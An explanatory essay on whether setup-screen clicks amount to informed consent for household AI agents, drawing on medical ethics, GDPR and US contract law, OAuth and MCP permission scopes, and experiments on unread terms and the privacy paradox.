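# Informed consent and default acceptance for AI agents in the home

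## What informed consent requires and what a household agent asks for

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to answer questions and to take actions through tools and accounts. A household agent is an AI agent with access to a home's devices, its occupants' accounts, or both. It may read messages, view camera footage, operate appliances and spend money. It usually gets these powers when one person goes through a setup screen. That person is the account holder, whose account controls the home system.

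Companies commonly call what happens on that screen consent. In medicine and research ethics, informed consent is permission that a person gives freely, understanding what it permits and able to refuse. Authorization is a more neutral word for the grant that lets an agent read certain data or take certain actions, whatever the quality of the decision behind it. An authorization can be technically complete and still fall well short of informed consent.

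Suppose a woman who lives with her partner and a teenage son connects a new agent to her email, calendar, a payment card, two cameras and the thermostat. Products request different permissions, but such connections can give the agent access to roughly the following.

| Connection | What the agent can read | What the agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| Email | Old and new messages, attachments, whatever other people wrote about themselves | Send, forward and delete messages; open password-reset links for other accounts |
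| Calendar | Appointments, places, names of other attendees | Accept, move and cancel meetings |
| Payment card | Purchases made through the linked account | Buy, book, subscribe |
| Cameras | Live and stored footage, times of coming and going | Start or stop recording, share clips |
| Thermostat | Settings, daily routine, signs that someone is home | Heat, cool or switch off |

The rows reveal more in combination than they do separately. A calendar, a thermostat schedule and a week of doorway footage together show when the house is empty. Chandra and Navneet (2025), in *Advancing Responsible Innovation in Agentic AI*, surveyed smart-home products and found that even simple devices allow this kind of inference, since smart lights can track presence and a water monitor's usage data can expose habits. They also describe a built-in conflict. Older systems waited for commands, while newer ones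 act on their own initiative, and to do so well they have to learn the household's routines and perhaps even its moods. An agent designed to be more useful will therefore request more access.

### The conditions in medical ethics

Bioethicists often break informed consent into five elements, which *Informed Consent* (Beauchamp and Faden, 1995) lists as disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and consent itself. Someone must tell the person what is proposed, and the person must understand it, be free from another's control, be capable of deciding, and actually agree. Disclosure must cover material information, meaning the risks a reasonable person would need to understand in order to choose, but it need not be exhaustive.

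In practice, people tend to reduce the list to its first item, disclosure. When the polling firm Louis Harris asked American physicians in 1982 what informed consent meant to them, only 26 percent mentioned the patient's permission or agreement, and in answer to a related question, 9 percent mentioned the patient making a choice. Most seemed to think it meant explaining things. Digital services do something similar with notice and consent, the legal approach that treats a practice as permitted once a company has disclosed it and the person has agreed. Critics object to this approach because so few people read the notice.

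Beauchamp and Faden distinguish two meanings of informed consent. The first is autonomous authorization, in which a person with substantial understanding, and substantially free of control by others, intentionally authorizes someone to do something. The second is approval that satisfies an institution's rules, whatever they are. A signed form may satisfy a hospital's rules without being an autonomous authorization, and a thoughtful minor may autonomously authorize a treatment but fail the hospital's age rule.

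To give autonomous authorization, a person must understand that they are authorizing something, and merely going along with a proposal does not count. Setup screens may fail this requirement more often than any other. Somebody who presses "Continue" to get the heating working may not realize they have authorized anything.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* reports an unresolved dispute about how much understanding valid consent requires. Many participants in clinical trials fail to grasp that they may receive a placebo, even after plain explanations. Some philosophers consider their consent defective. Others think a fair opportunity to understand is enough, and some would accept the consent of people who know they understand poorly and choose to go ahead anyway. For a household agent, a clear setup screen that the account holder skipped could still yield valid consent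 if opportunity is enough, but not if actual understanding is necessary.

The opportunity view is most plausible where the explanation is short enough that people can reasonably be expected to read it. What consent requires may also vary with the stakes. American research rules waive the information requirement for some minimal-risk studies, and by the same reasoning, permission to adjust a thermostat should require a less formal process than permission to spend money.

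### Two legal standards

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the European Union adopted in 2016, comes fairly close to the medical standard. Article 4(11) defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes, which the person gives by a statement or a clear affirmative action. Article 7 adds conditions:

- The company must be able to show that the person consented.
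- A request for consent inside a longer document must stand apart from the rest, in clear and plain language.
- The person may withdraw at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as agreeing.
- Anyone judging whether consent was free must give great weight to whether the company made a service conditional on data that the service does not need.

The European Commission illustrates the last condition with a film-streaming service that asks customers for their political beliefs or sexual orientation. Customers may think they have to answer to get the films, so their consent is "tied" and therefore not free. An agent that refused to run the thermostat without access to the mailbox would invite the same objection. The lawyer Thomas Helbing's *Consent (Article 4(11) GDPR)* notes that recital 32, in the regulation's preamble, rules out silence, pre-ticked boxes and inactivity as forms of consent,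 which also bears on presets.

However, these conditions apply only where a company relies on consent, which is one of six legal bases in Article 6. The others are necessity for a contract, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, and the legitimate interests of the company or a third party where the person's rights do not override them. A company could argue that its agent must read the calendar because managing the calendar is the service it contracted to provide, and if that argument succeeded, the conditions in Article 7 would not apply.

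Article 9 has a stricter rule for data that reveal such things as health, religion or political opinions, which a family's mailbox may well contain. It prohibits processing them unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Needing the data to perform an ordinary service contract is not an exception.

White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* in October 2026 that the member states had agreed on a position on proposed changes to the GDPR but the European Parliament had not, so the changes were not yet law.

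American contract law requires much less. Its central concept is assent, an outward sign of agreement. The Ninth Circuit's *Godun v. JustAnswer LLC* (2025) shows how a federal appeals court looks for assent on a web page. The plaintiffs had paid between $1 and $5 to ask an expert a question online. Under the site's terms, that payment enrolled them in a subscription costing $46 to $60 a month. When they sued, the company invoked an arbitration clause in the same terms.

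The court applied a two-part test under California law. The site must give reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms, and the user must do something, such as clicking a button, that unambiguously shows assent. The company lost because its notice to some plaintiffs was too hard to spot, and it had not explicitly told others which action would count as agreeing. Three of them had been shown a box that was already ticked.

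But the defects were in the layout and wording. A legible line beside the button, saying that clicking it meant agreeing to the terms, would probably have bound people who never opened them. Judge Ryan Nelson, who wrote the opinion, argued in a concurrence that even requiring such an explicit statement was a doctrinal mistake. The court also expects users to look harder for terms when they register an account, enter card details or download an app. Setting up a household agent may involve all three, which makes it easier for a court to find assent.

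### How an agent gets access

Setup usually relies on a standard called OAuth, which lets one program use a person's account at another service without receiving the password. The agent's software sends the account holder to the service's own login page, for example her email provider's. The provider checks who she is and shows a consent screen listing the permissions the agent is requesting. If she presses "Allow", the provider issues a token, a string of characters that gives the agent only the access she approved. The agent attaches the token to every later request.

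Each permission on the list is a scope. In OAuth, a scope is a label such as "files:read", and the service decides what the label covers. More broadly, a permission's scope is all the data, actions, recipients and time it covers. "Read files" identifies the data and the action but doesn't specify where the contents may go next.

Many agents reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that, according to IntuitionLabs, originated at the AI company Anthropic and became open source in November 2024. It gives language-model applications a uniform way to connect to tools and data, and Google's Home MCP extends it to household devices. A service runs an MCP server, and the agent, or the app hosting it, acts as the client. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025) describes clients making requests on behalf of "resource owners", here the account holder,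 and makes authorization optional for implementers. WorkOS, a vendor of login software, notes that the protocol also doesn't specify how to build the component that displays the consent screen. Each service therefore decides what the account holder reads.

Notes on the protocol's authorization rules by a developer writing as spinchange describe which permissions, or scopes, an agent's client should request. If the server has specified which scopes are necessary, the client requests those. Otherwise it requests every scope the server advertises. The rationale is that a general-purpose client lacks the information about the service to choose, so the service and the user can settle the right permissions at the consent screen. This is a reasonable way to divide work between programs, but it leaves the hardest judgement to the user, who may well have less information about the service than the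 client has.

Grants also tend to last and to grow. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) explains two mechanisms that the July 2026 version of the protocol clarifies. Refresh tokens let a client renew its access without a new login, which suits agents that keep working long after the user has left. Step-up authorization lets a client request more access when a task needs it, and the client should include the scopes it had already requested in the new request. The result can be a standing permission, which covers all future actions of a kind without the agent having to ask again.

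A valid token can permit an unwise action. *MCP Auth vs Tool-Call Authorization After the 2026-07-28 Spec*, from the access-control company Permit.io, recommends a separate check of the tool, the target and the circumstances at the moment of action. The company has a commercial interest in such checks, but the distinction is sound, because a token that permits sending email permits sending a resignation letter as well as a birthday greeting.

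### From collecting data to taking action

The GDPR's definition of consent covers whether a company may collect, keep, use or share someone's personal data. A household agent also needs permission to act in the account holder's name, and it is harder for the account holder to understand what they are agreeing to when they give that permission.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's analysis, a person consents to someone else's doing something to them, as described in a certain way. The description of an operation is fairly specific, but the description of an agent's task may be "manage my email", and nobody can list in advance all the acts that will cover.

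*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-day workshop at which thirty experts worked through such problems. It notes that one instruction can set off a long chain of dependent sub-actions, and that agents are non-deterministic, so the same instruction may produce a different chain each time. An agent told to arrange Saturday's dinner might search the guests' old emails for allergies, move a dental appointment, order food and send the gate code to a courier. The account holder asked for a dinner, but it is much less clear whether she authorized the agent to share the gate code.

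The account holder's partner and son appear in the footage, but neither they nor the guests saw the setup screen. Under the GDPR, people consent to the processing of data about themselves, so the account holder's click cannot replace her partner's consent, though the company may have another legal basis. When a company relies on consent for an online service offered directly to children, a child under 16 needs a parent's authorization, and member states may lower that age to 13.

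According to the theory of contextual integrity, a flow of information is acceptable when it fits the norms of the setting it came from. A friend who emails about a diagnosis expects the account holder to read it. If the agent passes the diagnosis to a caterer, it breaks the norm under which the friend wrote, whatever the account holder agreed to.

An agent's actions can also be hard to undo. Withdrawing consent under Article 7 stops future processing but does not affect the lawfulness of earlier processing. Deleting data may still repair some of the harm, but it cannot recall a message that has reached the wrong person or fix pipes that froze because the agent turned off the heating.

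Open-ended permission can be legitimate, and people routinely give it to accountants and house-sitters. Bioethicists usually disapprove of blanket consent, but since 2018 American rules have let people who donate blood in a trial authorize its use in any future trial. A waiver that the person can cancel at will is also fairly compatible with autonomy. By that standard, an open-ended grant to an agent could qualify as informed if the account holder knew it was open-ended, had a realistic idea of the worst it could lead to, and could withdraw it.

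The comparison with the accountant has a limit, though, because professionals commonly owe fiduciary duties, which are legal obligations to act in the client's interest however little the client understood. Being able to withdraw permission also seems to matter a good deal in homes. In *The UX of Things*, Chalhoub (2022) interviewed smart-home users and studied six British households over time, and came to treat consent as a changing relationship with a life cycle, which is hard to reconcile with asking for it on a single screen on the first evening.

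The obvious fix is the approval prompt, a request to allow or refuse one action just before the agent takes it. It replaces the vague description with a concrete one. But users who see many prompts tend to approve them without reading them, a problem called approval fatigue.

### Default acceptance

Default acceptance means agreeing by leaving a preset option in place or pressing the most prominent button, without weighing the choice. Its effect depends on whether the preset requires the agent to wait until the person actively gives permission (opt-in) or lets it proceed until the person objects (opt-out). Designers can also use dark patterns, interface designs that steer people toward choices they would not otherwise make.

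Standards of consent differ on whether accepting a default is enough. Under contract law it often is, if the notice was visible and the button clearly labelled. Under the GDPR, leaving a preset untouched is not consent. Clicking a bright "Accept" button without reading is an affirmative action, so the remaining question is whether that action was informed and free. In medical ethics, silence is sometimes enough. A patient who does not protest as a nurse approaches with a syringe has consented tacitly, because a shared convention gives the silence its meaning. Critics regard presumed consent as a fiction when there is no such convention, and household agents are too new to have settled conventions.

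Default acceptance may sometimes amount to informed consent. The account holder may have set up the same agent in her last flat and thought the matter through then, or she may have decided, knowing the risks, to trust the maker's settings. Some go further and treat acceptance as evidence of what people really want. They can point to the privacy paradox, the gap between how much people say they care about privacy and how much data they give away.

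The company's log records the same single click, or no click, for a person who decided to accept the defaults and for a person who never noticed there was a decision to make. Whether default acceptance meets the conditions of informed consent is therefore partly an empirical question, which depends on what people had read, what they believed they were allowing, and whether they would have ended up with the same permissions under a different preset.

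## An experiment on terms accepted unread

To measure how much people read before they agree to online terms, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, asked 543 undergraduates to sign up for an invented social network called NameDrop. According to PCWorld, the students came from one large communication class and believed their university was working with NameDrop to evaluate the site before its launch. They could open the privacy policy or choose a "quick join" option that accepted it unopened. The terms of service, the contract for using the site, had no such shortcut, so every student at least saw that page.

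The researchers planted two clauses in the terms. One let NameDrop share users' data with employers and the US National Security Agency. The other required users to hand over their first-born child as payment. The wording that Jeff Sovern quoted on a consumer-law blog kept the agreement enforceable until 2050, so it also covered students without children. The researchers concluded that 98 percent of the students had missed these clauses.

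*Older Adults and "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"* (Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, 2022) reports a repeat of the experiment with 500 Americans aged 50 and over. This time the terms required users to give up a kidney instead of the child, and a surgeon would remove it within six months at the user's expense. Four participants raised this as a concern.

| | 543 students | 500 adults aged 50 and over |
|---|---|---|
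| Accepted the privacy policy without opening it | 74% | 77.6% |
| Average time on the privacy policy, among those who opened it | 73 seconds | 70 seconds |
| Time needed to read it | 29–32 minutes | 26–44 minutes |
| Average time on the terms of service | 51 seconds | 81 seconds |
| Time needed to read them | 15–17 minutes | 16–27 minutes |
| Agreed to the privacy policy | 97% | 91.4% |
| Agreed to the terms of service | 93% | 83.4% |

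A few slow readers pull these averages up. The median student spent 14 seconds on the terms, which is enough for about 60 words.

The repeat of the experiment also included a clause that is more relevant to the home than the kidney clause. It let NameDrop turn on any device's camera or microphone at any time, with no notice beyond that line in the privacy policy. Of the 500 participants, 457 agreed to the policy, including 388 who had not opened it, and one person mentioned the clause afterwards.

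The counts of people who "missed" a clause may be too high. In the repeat, the researchers asked an open question about concerns and assumed that anyone who didn't mention a clause had probably not noticed it. Some people may have seen the kidney clause, taken it for a joke and said nothing. The students' 98 percent probably rests on a similar inference. The reading times are firmer evidence, because half a minute is too short to read 4,700 words.

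The older sample helps answer the objection that students are careless, although it was three-quarters female and fairly young for its age range. A bigger problem is that the stakes were low. Participants had not chosen the site, they had reason to trust a university, and no court would enforce the forfeit of a child or a kidney. The panel members were also working for pay, and their whole survey took 23 minutes on average, less time than they would have needed to read the privacy policy alone. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch reply that people rely on trust outside experiments too, for example when a friend recommends a service. Still, someone connecting her own payment card and cameras has more to lose than a NameDrop tester and might read more.

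### Shoppers who could have opened the terms

People who are about to spend their own money don't seem to read much more. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2009), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, used records of every page that a panel of American households visited in January 2007. They chose 66 companies that offered software online and let shoppers open the licence agreement before buying. They left out companies that made shoppers click "I agree" at the checkout, so the study measures who looks at terms voluntarily.

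Across 120,545 visits to the software retailers, shoppers opened a licence 55 times. The rate never rose above 0.17 percent, even under stricter definitions of a shopper, such as counting only people who had started to pay. The median time on the licence page was 29 seconds, but a typical licence took eight to ten minutes to read. In the final paper, published in 2014 and covering 90 companies and 48,154 monthly visitors, Bakos and colleagues again found that one or two shoppers in every 1,000 opened the terms.

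These data are old, and they concern ordinary software that could do far less damage than a household agent. Visitors were more likely to open the licences of small companies and of free software, where they had more reason to be suspicious, which suggests that shoppers aren't simply careless. Relying on a well-known company's reputation may be reasonable, but shoppers who skip its terms still don't know what those terms permit.

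### What reading everything would cost

McDonald and Cranor, in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*, estimated how long Americans would need if they read the policy of every website they visited, once a year. Their calculation multiplies the time per policy by the number of sites:

- The median policy among 75 popular sites had 2,514 words, which takes about ten minutes at 250 words a minute.
- They scaled up traffic figures from March 2008 to about 1,462 different sites a year.
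- The product is roughly 244 hours a year, or 40 minutes a day.

Skimming for the answer to one simple question would still take 154 hours. By their estimates of what people's time is worth, if everyone online read the policies in full, it would cost the United States about $781 billion a year, compared with roughly $21 billion in online advertising revenue.

The number of sites is the least certain input, since nobody had good annual figures. Most people also don't need to read every policy. Someone who worries only about card theft, for example, can skip the policies of sites that never ask for a card. But the estimate leaves out the time needed to compare companies' policies, which people would have to do for their choices to put pressure on companies.

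Even in a household with only one agent, someone who connects it to email, a calendar, a card, cameras and a thermostat is dealing with up to six companies. Reading their policies at ten minutes each would take up to an hour, when the person may just want to get the heating working. Each shop where the agent later buys something may also have its own terms.

Software could do some of this reading for her. McDonald and Cranor describe an earlier attempt, a standard called P3P, under which websites published their policies in a format that a browser could check against the user's preferences. Popular browsers supported P3P, but most users never became familiar with it. A language model can summarize a long policy from its ordinary text in seconds, which removes most of the reading time that McDonald and Cranor counted. But the summary cannot supply what the policy leaves unspecified, which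 may be most of what matters for an agent.

### Why a better notice may not help

The legal scholar Daniel Solove uses the term "privacy self-management" for giving people notices, choices and rights over their data and leaving them to protect themselves. In 2013 he argued that people can rarely make these choices well, but that taking the choices away would override the wishes of people who gladly trade data for a discount or a free service.

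Solove (2024), in *Murky Consent*, goes further and argues that most consent in privacy law is a fiction. He borrows the philosopher Heidi Hurd's idea that consent works moral magic, since it "turns a trespass into a dinner party". American law often treats people as having consented when they merely fail to opt out, but Solove thinks inaction is no evidence of agreement. He considers Europe's requirement of an affirmative act better but impractical, because requests from thousands of organizations wear people down. On the TeachPrivacy blog, he adds that after a quarter century of studying privacy he still can't make thoughtful choices about his own. To judge the risks properly, he would have to question each company's engineers and review its algorithms, security measures and data-transfer agreements.

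Solove proposes treating most privacy consent as "murky", somewhere between consent and its absence. A click would then give the company only a weak licence, which would come with duties of loyalty and care and could be found invalid by a regulator. He limits the argument to personal data, but extending it to an agent's purchases and messages seems fair, because an account holder can know even less about an action that nobody has yet chosen than about a company's existing data practices.

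Doubts like his extend beyond privacy law. *Disconsents* (Levinson and Pozen, 2026) documents a growing reliance on consent throughout American law, alongside growing doubts about whether people can really give it and what it justifies when they do.

Solove objects that a notice short and simple enough to read can describe complex privacy practices only in vague generalities. Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum, who developed this criticism of notice and consent before him, described it as a transparency paradox, because adding the details that matter makes a notice too long to understand.

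A company that runs an ordinary website could write the long notice, because it knows, or could find out, what it does with the data. The maker of a household agent could not, because nobody can list the agent's future acts in advance. A line such as "may share information with others to complete tasks" is short and true, but it would not lead anyone to expect the agent to give a courier the gate code.

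Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, find a similar gap in generative AI. A voice actor may agree to let a company use her recordings for audiobooks, but the resulting model could imitate her endorsing a politician. They call this the scope problem, since she can consent to the use of her data but can't foresee everything it will make possible. They also argue that she cannot fully withdraw, because engineers can hardly remove one person's influence from a trained model. Consent to a household agent is easier to withdraw if the company has not trained a model on the account holder's messages, since she can usually disconnect her mailbox and stop further access.

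### Unwitting, coerced and incapacitated consent

So far the criticism has mostly concerned knowledge, but consent can fail in other ways. In *The Pathologies of Digital Consent*, Richards and Hartzog distinguish three kinds of defective consent, which they call unwitting, coerced and incapacitated.

Consent is unwitting when people don't realize that they are agreeing, or don't grasp what they are agreeing to. The NameDrop participants who skipped the policy with the camera clause are a clear example. With a household agent, even someone who reads every word gives partly unwitting consent. This matters more when the agent may send any email to anyone than when it may only adjust the heating within a few degrees.

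Whether consent is coerced depends on the consequences of refusing. A tenant might move into a flat where the landlord's agent controls the locks, or a manufacturer might retire its old app so that a working thermostat responds only to the new agent. Even an excellent notice would not help the tenant or the thermostat's owner, since both may understand the terms perfectly and still have no tolerable way to decline them.

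Incapacitated consent comes from someone who lacks the capacity to give it, such as a young child or a person with advanced dementia. Such people are more common in homes than in offices. A daughter who installs an agent to watch over her father may be acting in his interest, but her click isn't his consent, and neither is his "yes" to a voice assistant if he can't follow the question.

Richards and Hartzog also list three conditions under which digital consent is most likely to be valid: people face the choice rarely, they can easily imagine the harm, and they have good reason to take the decision seriously. Setting up a household agent meets the first and third conditions reasonably well, because people seldom do it and seeing a payment card on the screen should make them take it seriously. The harm is harder to imagine, because the setup screen lists connections such as "calendar" and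 "email" rather than what could go wrong with them. Approval prompts would make the harm easier to imagine, but people would then face the choice often.

### Whether a few readers protect the rest

Defenders of standard terms accept that hardly anyone reads them, but argue that a few readers may be enough to protect the rest. Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde worked out a version of this "informed minority" argument for contract terms in 1979. A seller that cannot tell readers from non-readers has to offer everyone the same contract, and if enough readers would walk away from a bad one, offering good terms to all is more profitable. Courts have used similar reasoning. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), Judge Frank Easterbrook enforced a software licence on the ground that competition among vendors protects consumers.

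The share of buyers who must read the terms before a seller gains by offering good ones depends on what good terms cost. Bakos and colleagues set out a model of this, simplified here. Let *p* be the price of a program that costs almost nothing to copy, *c* the extra cost per sale of offering good terms, and *r* the share of buyers who read. Suppose readers refuse bad terms and everybody else buys regardless. For each potential buyer, the seller then earns *p* − *c* with good terms and (1 − *r*)*p* with bad terms. Good terms are more profitable only if *r* is greater than *c*/*p*.

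To estimate *c* roughly, the researchers used technical support, an important term in software licences. Sellers typically charged 25 to 30 percent of a program's price for a year of support, so the researchers assumed that providing it cost about 20 percent of the price. At least a fifth of buyers would then have to read the terms for sellers to include support, about 200 times the share the researchers observed. With so few readers, sellers would offer only improvements that cost them almost nothing.

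A household agent could need fewer readers. If a company charges $20 a month and earns another $1 by reusing the household's data, it would give up that dollar once about 5 percent of customers read the terms and refused. That is still far more than the one or two in 1,000 who opened software licences. The argument also assumes that everyone gets the same terms, which is a bigger weakness for agents than for boxed software because an agent's maker can add a switch to turn off data reuse. The few customers who read the terms and object can then use the switch and stay, while the company keeps reuse on by default for everyone else, so the readers protect only themselves.

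Bakos and colleagues' results make an informed minority of shoppers implausible in that market, but they acknowledge that companies may still offer decent terms to protect their reputations. One journalist who finds an outrageous clause can inform thousands of people who never open a licence. This is probably the best form of the defence, and it has some force for household agents, since reviewers can run an agent for a month and report what it did. But they would learn how it behaved with their own mail and instructions, and the same product may act differently in another home.

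### Shorter notices and labels

The case for privacy labels starts with a comparison to food labels. McDonald and Cranor explain that shoppers cannot judge the nutritional content of a food even after eating it, but a printed label lets them compare products before they buy. A standard privacy label could let them compare cameras or thermostats in the same way.

Some evidence suggests that people look at a short text if it is put in front of them. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch describe a 2013 experiment by Nili Steinfeld, in which almost 80 percent of 64 participants ticked the box without opening the linked policy. Another group saw a 451-word policy on the screen and spent close to a minute on it. At an ordinary reading speed, that is long enough to read about half the text, a much larger share than in the NameDrop experiment. The experiment doesn't establish that they understood the policy or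 would have refused a bad one.

Obar (2016), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, a submission to Canada's privacy commissioner, concludes that the length and complexity of policies are only part of the problem. The students had come to join a network, and many praised the quick-join option because it kept the policies out of their way. One called it a hassle to deal with privacy pages when the site offered "something much more interesting". Obar suggests giving people the kind of support they get with their tax returns.

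More recent work tries to fit privacy into what people are already doing. Windl (2025), in *Human-Centered Privacy in Intelligent Environments*, observes that managing privacy is rarely anyone's main goal. She and her colleagues built interactive labels for smart-home devices that explain what a device does with data and let people control that according to how they use the device. They also built a physical privacy hub that works with devices from different makers, and tested it in everyday use. Putting the control next to the explanation improves on a printed label, because a person who dislikes what she reads can do something about it without returning the product.

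Labels suit a camera better than an agent because the camera's manufacturer knows what is in the product when it prints the label. An agent's maker has no comparable list of contents, but its label could state limits instead, such as the most the agent can spend in a week, whether it can write to strangers, and whether it can unlock the door. Such a list can be both short and accurate, as long as the software enforces the limits.

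## The MIT experiment on the privacy paradox

Some people who accept terms unread may not mind what the terms allow. Reading them would then rarely have changed their decision, and the maker of a household agent could argue that the click recorded what the account holder wanted. The main evidence for this view is the privacy paradox, the mismatch between what people say about privacy and what they do.

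### Where the paradox comes from

In 2000, Sarah Spiekermann, Jens Grossklags and Bettina Berendt compared people's stated attitudes to privacy with what they told a humanlike 3-D sales bot in an online shop. Solove (2021), in *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox*, reports that participants had to sign an agreement allowing their data to be sold to an anonymous entity, and that many of the bot's questions had no legitimate purpose. Cofone (2026), in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, lists some of the topics, including how photogenic and how conceited the shopper was. Most participants revealed enough in one session for someone to build a fairly detailed profile of them. Those with high and low concern about privacy disclosed about the same amount, although the researchers had expected worried shoppers to disclose less.

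Patricia Norberg, Daniel Horne and David Horne named the privacy paradox in 2007, in an article comparing people's intentions to disclose personal information with their behaviour. By then other researchers had found similar gaps. In a 2005 study by Alessandro Acquisti and Jens Grossklags, 87.5 percent of the people most worried about giving out details such as their name and address had signed up for a loyalty card using their real details.

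A later study by Lior Strahilevitz and Matthew Kugler is closer to the case of a household agent, because it concerned software that reads people's mail. Respondents rated Gmail's automated analysis of their messages 7.63 out of 10 for intrusiveness, but only about 35 percent said they would pay anything for an email service without it. Those willing to pay offered a median of $15 a year. These are all survey answers, so they don't show what people do when they have to choose.

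### Bitcoin, pizza and a list of wallets

In *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture* (2026; first version 2017), Athey, Catalini and colleagues studied the choices students made during a real product launch. In 2014, MIT started a project to encourage its students to experiment with Bitcoin, a digital currency. Athey and colleagues report that the experiment distributed bitcoin to all 4,494 undergraduates. The researchers could compare what students said about privacy with what they did, and they varied three small features of the situation.

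In one part of the experiment, the researchers asked students for their friends' email addresses and offered some of the students pizza in return. The offer sharply reduced the share of students who protected their friends' privacy. Athey and colleagues treat this as an instance of the privacy paradox, in which consumers say they care about privacy but give up private data for very little.

The researchers also randomized the order in which they listed digital wallets, the software students needed to hold and spend bitcoin. Wallets differ in how much they reveal to the company behind them, to the public and to governments. The random order made a given wallet slightly harder for some students to find and choose than for others. This small difference in effort noticeably affected which wallet students adopted, and their choices often contrasted sharply with their stated privacy preferences.

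Athey and colleagues also showed some students a reassuring text about encryption, the scrambling of data so that outsiders cannot read it. The text was irrelevant to the choice the students faced, but it made them less likely to avoid surveillance, regardless of what they had said about privacy.

Giving students more information about the privacy trade-offs didn't bring their choices closer to their stated preferences, so the researchers doubt that notice and choice can protect people. Athey told Stanford News (2017) that people generally seem unwilling to take "even very small actions to preserve their privacy", although they express frustration at losing it.

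MIT undergraduates probably understand digital wallets better than most people do, so technical ignorance is a less likely explanation here than elsewhere. But the students received the currency through a university project, and a friend's email address is not very sensitive. They may have judged, correctly, that little was at stake.

A household agent's setup screen can contain all three features. It may offer a free month for connecting the mailbox, put the broadest permission at the top of the list, and state that encryption protects the connection. That statement can be true without addressing the main risk, because encryption keeps outsiders from reading the mail on its way to the agent but doesn't limit what the agent does with it afterwards.

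In the pizza condition, the students were giving away other people's data. Even if a student's choice accurately showed how much he valued his friends' privacy, it didn't show how much they valued it. An account holder who connects her mailbox likewise gives away her correspondents' messages.

### The case for taking acceptance at face value

Economists often infer what people value from choices that require them to give something up, a method they call revealed preference. People can say in a survey that privacy matters a great deal without giving anything up. When they sign up for a service, protecting their privacy means giving up convenience, money or time, so on this view their choices there are better evidence of how much they value it. Solove calls this the behavior valuation argument, and notes that its proponents often conclude that governments should regulate privacy less.

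In the argument's most plausible form, people may value privacy somewhat, but less than a working thermostat and an assistant that handles the calendar. Someone can likewise care about her health and still eat cake, and eating it doesn't prove that she was tricked. If a regulator made the agent harder to set up because of people's stated privacy concerns, it could leave them worse off by their own standards.

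Alastair Beresford, Dorothea Kübler and Sören Preibusch had people in Germany buy a DVD from one of two otherwise identical online stores. One store asked for the buyer's date of birth and monthly income, and the other for the year of birth and favourite colour. When the more intrusive store was a euro cheaper, nearly everyone bought there, although 95 percent had said they were interested in protecting their personal information. When the prices were equal, Cofone reports, buyers showed no preference between the stores. The second result is more striking, because buyers could have chosen the less intrusive store at no extra cost.

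Ignorance doesn't explain every case. In Susanne Barth and colleagues' 2019 study of smartphone apps, participants had technical backgrounds and an above-average understanding of privacy intrusions but still weren't willing to pay for privacy.

Some evidence suggests that default acceptance can serve people well. In *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) modelled consumers' choices about cookies, the small files that websites use to track visitors. Among policies that require a separate decision on each site, consumers did best when the banner displayed every option clearly and treated silence as acceptance. But the same research found substantial confusion about what the default settings were, and letting people decide once, in the browser, brought much larger gains than improving the banners. The result also may not apply to home agents, which, unlike cookies, can send emails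 or unlock doors.

The MIT results fit the revealed-preference view only in part. The pizza result fits well, since a small reward was enough to outweigh whatever value students put on their friends' privacy. The effect of the wallet order is also compatible with it, because people who don't mind which wallet they get may as well take the first. But the effect of the encryption text is harder to explain this way. Students who didn't care about surveillance had no reason to avoid it, so the reassuring text could only change the behaviour of students who cared at least a little, and it did so without giving them any relevant reason.

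### Two dollars for an anonymous gift card

The rival interpretation is that people's behaviour depends so much on small inconveniences and on how someone presents the choice that it doesn't reveal a stable value. The clearest evidence comes from *What Is Privacy Worth?* (Acquisti, John and Loewenstein, 2013), in which researchers at a shopping mall near Pittsburgh offered 349 women gift cards for filling in a survey. The survey was a decoy; the researchers wanted to see whether the women would take a $10 Visa card that nobody would link to their name or a $12 one that would link their name to their purchases.

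Some women received the anonymous card and others the identified one, and all of them could swap their card for the other kind. Swapping took almost no effort because the cards lay in two bins within arm's reach. Two more groups chose from a sheet that described both cards, listed in a different order for each group.

Standard economic theory predicts the same result in every group. Let *u*(*w*, *p*) be the value a shopper places on a card worth *w* dollars with privacy level *p*. She should choose the anonymous card whenever *u*(10, anonymous) > *u*(12, identified). Which card she held first should not matter, because it is not part of that comparison.

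| How the shopper met the choice | Ended with the anonymous $10 card |
|---|---|
| Started with the anonymous card | 37 of 71 (52.1%) |
| Chose from a sheet with the anonymous card first | 35 of 83 (42.2%) |
| Chose from a sheet with the identified card first | 16 of 60 (26.7%) |
| Started with the identified card | 6 of 62 (9.7%) |

Shoppers were therefore about five times as likely to end up with the anonymous card if they started with it. The gap between the two middle rows is less certain because it falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. A fifth group chose between an identified $10 card and an anonymous $12 card, and 95.7 percent took the anonymous one, so the women evidently understood the offer.

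Acquisti and colleagues relate this to the difference between willingness to accept, the least someone would take to give a thing up, and willingness to pay, the most she would spend to get it. People commonly ask more than they would pay, probably because losses matter more to them than equal gains. To estimate the gap, the researchers assumed that everyone who chose anonymity valued it at exactly $2 and that everyone else valued it at nothing. The average value was then about $1.04 among women who started with the anonymous card and $0.19 among those who started with the other, a ratio of 5.47. The average ratio for ordinary private goods is 2.92. The 5.47 depends on that crude assumption, but the difference between the 52 and 10 percent who chose anonymity does not.

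A defender of revealed preference can fairly reply that the same effect occurs with ordinary goods, and nobody concludes that buying them isn't a real choice. But Acquisti and colleagues point out that ordinary goods trade in markets with visible prices, which give buyers something to compare an offer with. People mostly give up privacy as part of some other transaction, such as joining a loyalty scheme, and never see a separate price for it.

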